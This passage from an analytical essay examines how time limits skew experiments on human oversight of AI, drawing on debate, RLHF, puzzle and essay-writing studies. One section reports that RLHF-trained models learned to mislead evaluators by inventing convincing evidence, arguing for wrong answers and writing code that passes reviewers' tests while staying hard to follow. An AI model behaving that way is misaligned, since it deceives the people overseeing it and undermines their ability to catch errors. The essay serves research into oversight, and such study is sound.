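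Real questions differ in difficulty, so the illusion would be smaller. But Parrish and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. They selected some distractors only because at least three of five hurried readers had chosen them, and others only because unhurried readers had called them the best distractor. Workers who saw just the story did better on questions with the first kind of distractor (70%) than on questions with the second kind (62.5%). Parrish and colleagues expected the opposite and had no convincing explanation. Hurried readers may have chosen some of the first kind by chance.

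Researchers can avoid the problem by giving new readers the same questions and deadline without the aid. They should also test both groups at the same stage of the study, since people get better with practice at searching under pressure. In Pang and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of hurried readers rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, a larger improvement than most oversight aids produce. Some of that rise may have come from changes in the questions or the removal of weaker readers.

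### Accepting wrong answers in three or ten minutes

Deadlines also affect studies of how easily AI systems mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small, now outdated models with rewards that imitated human feedback. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a QuALITY question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote.

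The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task | What the reward imitated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of answers about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Reviewers who run two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, but the models' accuracy barely improved. After training, the reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but often passed the reviewers' own tests.

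Readers used the full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, so the deadline may well have affected their judgements, but Wen and colleagues never varied it. With half an hour, readers might have found that a quotation was invented, and programmers could have written more tests. The increase might then have been much smaller, or it might have persisted because people had stopped looking for errors. The effect can occur without hurried feedback, because the reward in the first row imitated people who had judged answers without a time limit.

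The response format may have exaggerated the increase. People reported their confidence in each output as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted 50% as a rejection. Suppose people accepted 41 of 100 wrong answers before training, rejected 39 and were unsure about 20, and after training they accepted 65, rejected 30 and were unsure about 5. (Only the 41 and 65 come from the study.) If unsure responses count as rejections, the false positive rate rises by 24 points, from 41% to 65%. If the unsure people had to choose and split evenly, it would rise by 16.5 points, from 51% to 67.5%.

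The confidence figures are also hard to interpret because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the payment was not a proper scoring rule. For a programming judgement, people earned the following amounts:

| Response | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

If p is the probability that the judgement is right, claiming certainty earns 1 + 8p dollars on average and claiming 75% confidence earns 2 + 2p. Certainty pays better whenever p is above 1/6, so even someone with no idea would earn more on average by claiming to be certain. The payments were the same before and after training, so they can't easily explain why people accepted more wrong programs, but because of them the answers can't be treated as honest probabilities.

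### Experiments that vary the time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) directly varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles about which medicine would suit a sick alien. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one worth half a point 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 70%.

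In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, while others saw no timers. The table includes people who had no AI, who saw its recommendation immediately, or who saw it only after giving their own answer. The points are estimates from the average scores and times.

| AI help | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Points in 20 minutes | Poor recommendations followed |
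|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | 9 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | 14 | – |
| Immediate | No | 77% | 76 | 12 | 41% |
| Immediate | Yes | 74% | 41 | 22 | 59% |
| After own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 12 | 36% |
| After own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 17 | 44% |

Immediate recommendations raised the average score by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them, mainly because hurried people did so badly alone. This is consistent with deadlines inflating an aid's benefit by lowering the scores of people who work without it. But the 12-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 14 points. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people alternated between periods with and without timers, and the gain was 16 points without timers and 13 with them. People in that experiment kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden an effect.

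The three measures of performance rank the aids differently. Under time pressure, people given immediate recommendations earned the most points, but average scores were similar whether the recommendation came before or after their own answer. People given immediate recommendations also followed significantly more of the poor ones. Total points are a particularly misleading measure of oversight, because a person who accepted every recommendation within five seconds would earn about 168 points in 20 minutes, far more than anyone who checked the AI's work.

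#### Why the order of advice matters

Time pressure seems to make people stick with the first answer they see or give. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people saw an AI's prediction at the start of each task. According to Mastrianni and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to move away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, and more time made them more likely to accept it. A deadline might therefore increase deference to the AI in a one-step study and reduce it in a two-step study. Swaroop and colleagues note that Cao and colleagues' results also depended on the task and on which stage the researchers shortened.

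Recording how long people take is weaker evidence than limiting their time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who spent longer on a decision rejected more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They may have rejected the advice because they thought for longer, or taken longer because they disagreed with it.

#### When the deadline reverses the result

A writing task produced the clearest reversal. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company that had polluted the town's water was offering to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and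 for assessing their reliability, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to an AI chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.74 points higher than people without it. With 30 minutes, they scored 1.05 points lower. Neither difference was significant by itself, but the chatbot's effect changed by 1.79 points between the two time limits, with a margin of error of about 1.6 based on the reported standard errors. In a test across all four kinds of access, the effect of access also depended on the time limit (p < 0.001). The evidence that the time limit changed the chatbot's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the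 chatbot helped at 10 minutes or harmed at 30.

A lack of reading time can't explain the harm at 30 minutes, because people had plenty of time to read. Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting with the chatbot limited people's own thinking. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people without the chatbot made about two more arguments of their own, while people who had it throughout made almost no more. A lack of reading time may explain the low score of people who had 10 minutes and could use the chatbot only at the end. They had just over three minutes with it, and many reported that they could not use it effectively.

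An essay score measures how much people write as well as how well they judge. Participants also rated whether each document was trustworthy, which is closer to what an overseer does. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout were right 28% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. With 30 minutes, the figures were 34% and 44%, and only this second difference was significant. The essay scores suggest that the chatbot's value depended on the deadline, but the ratings give no sign that it helped at either one.
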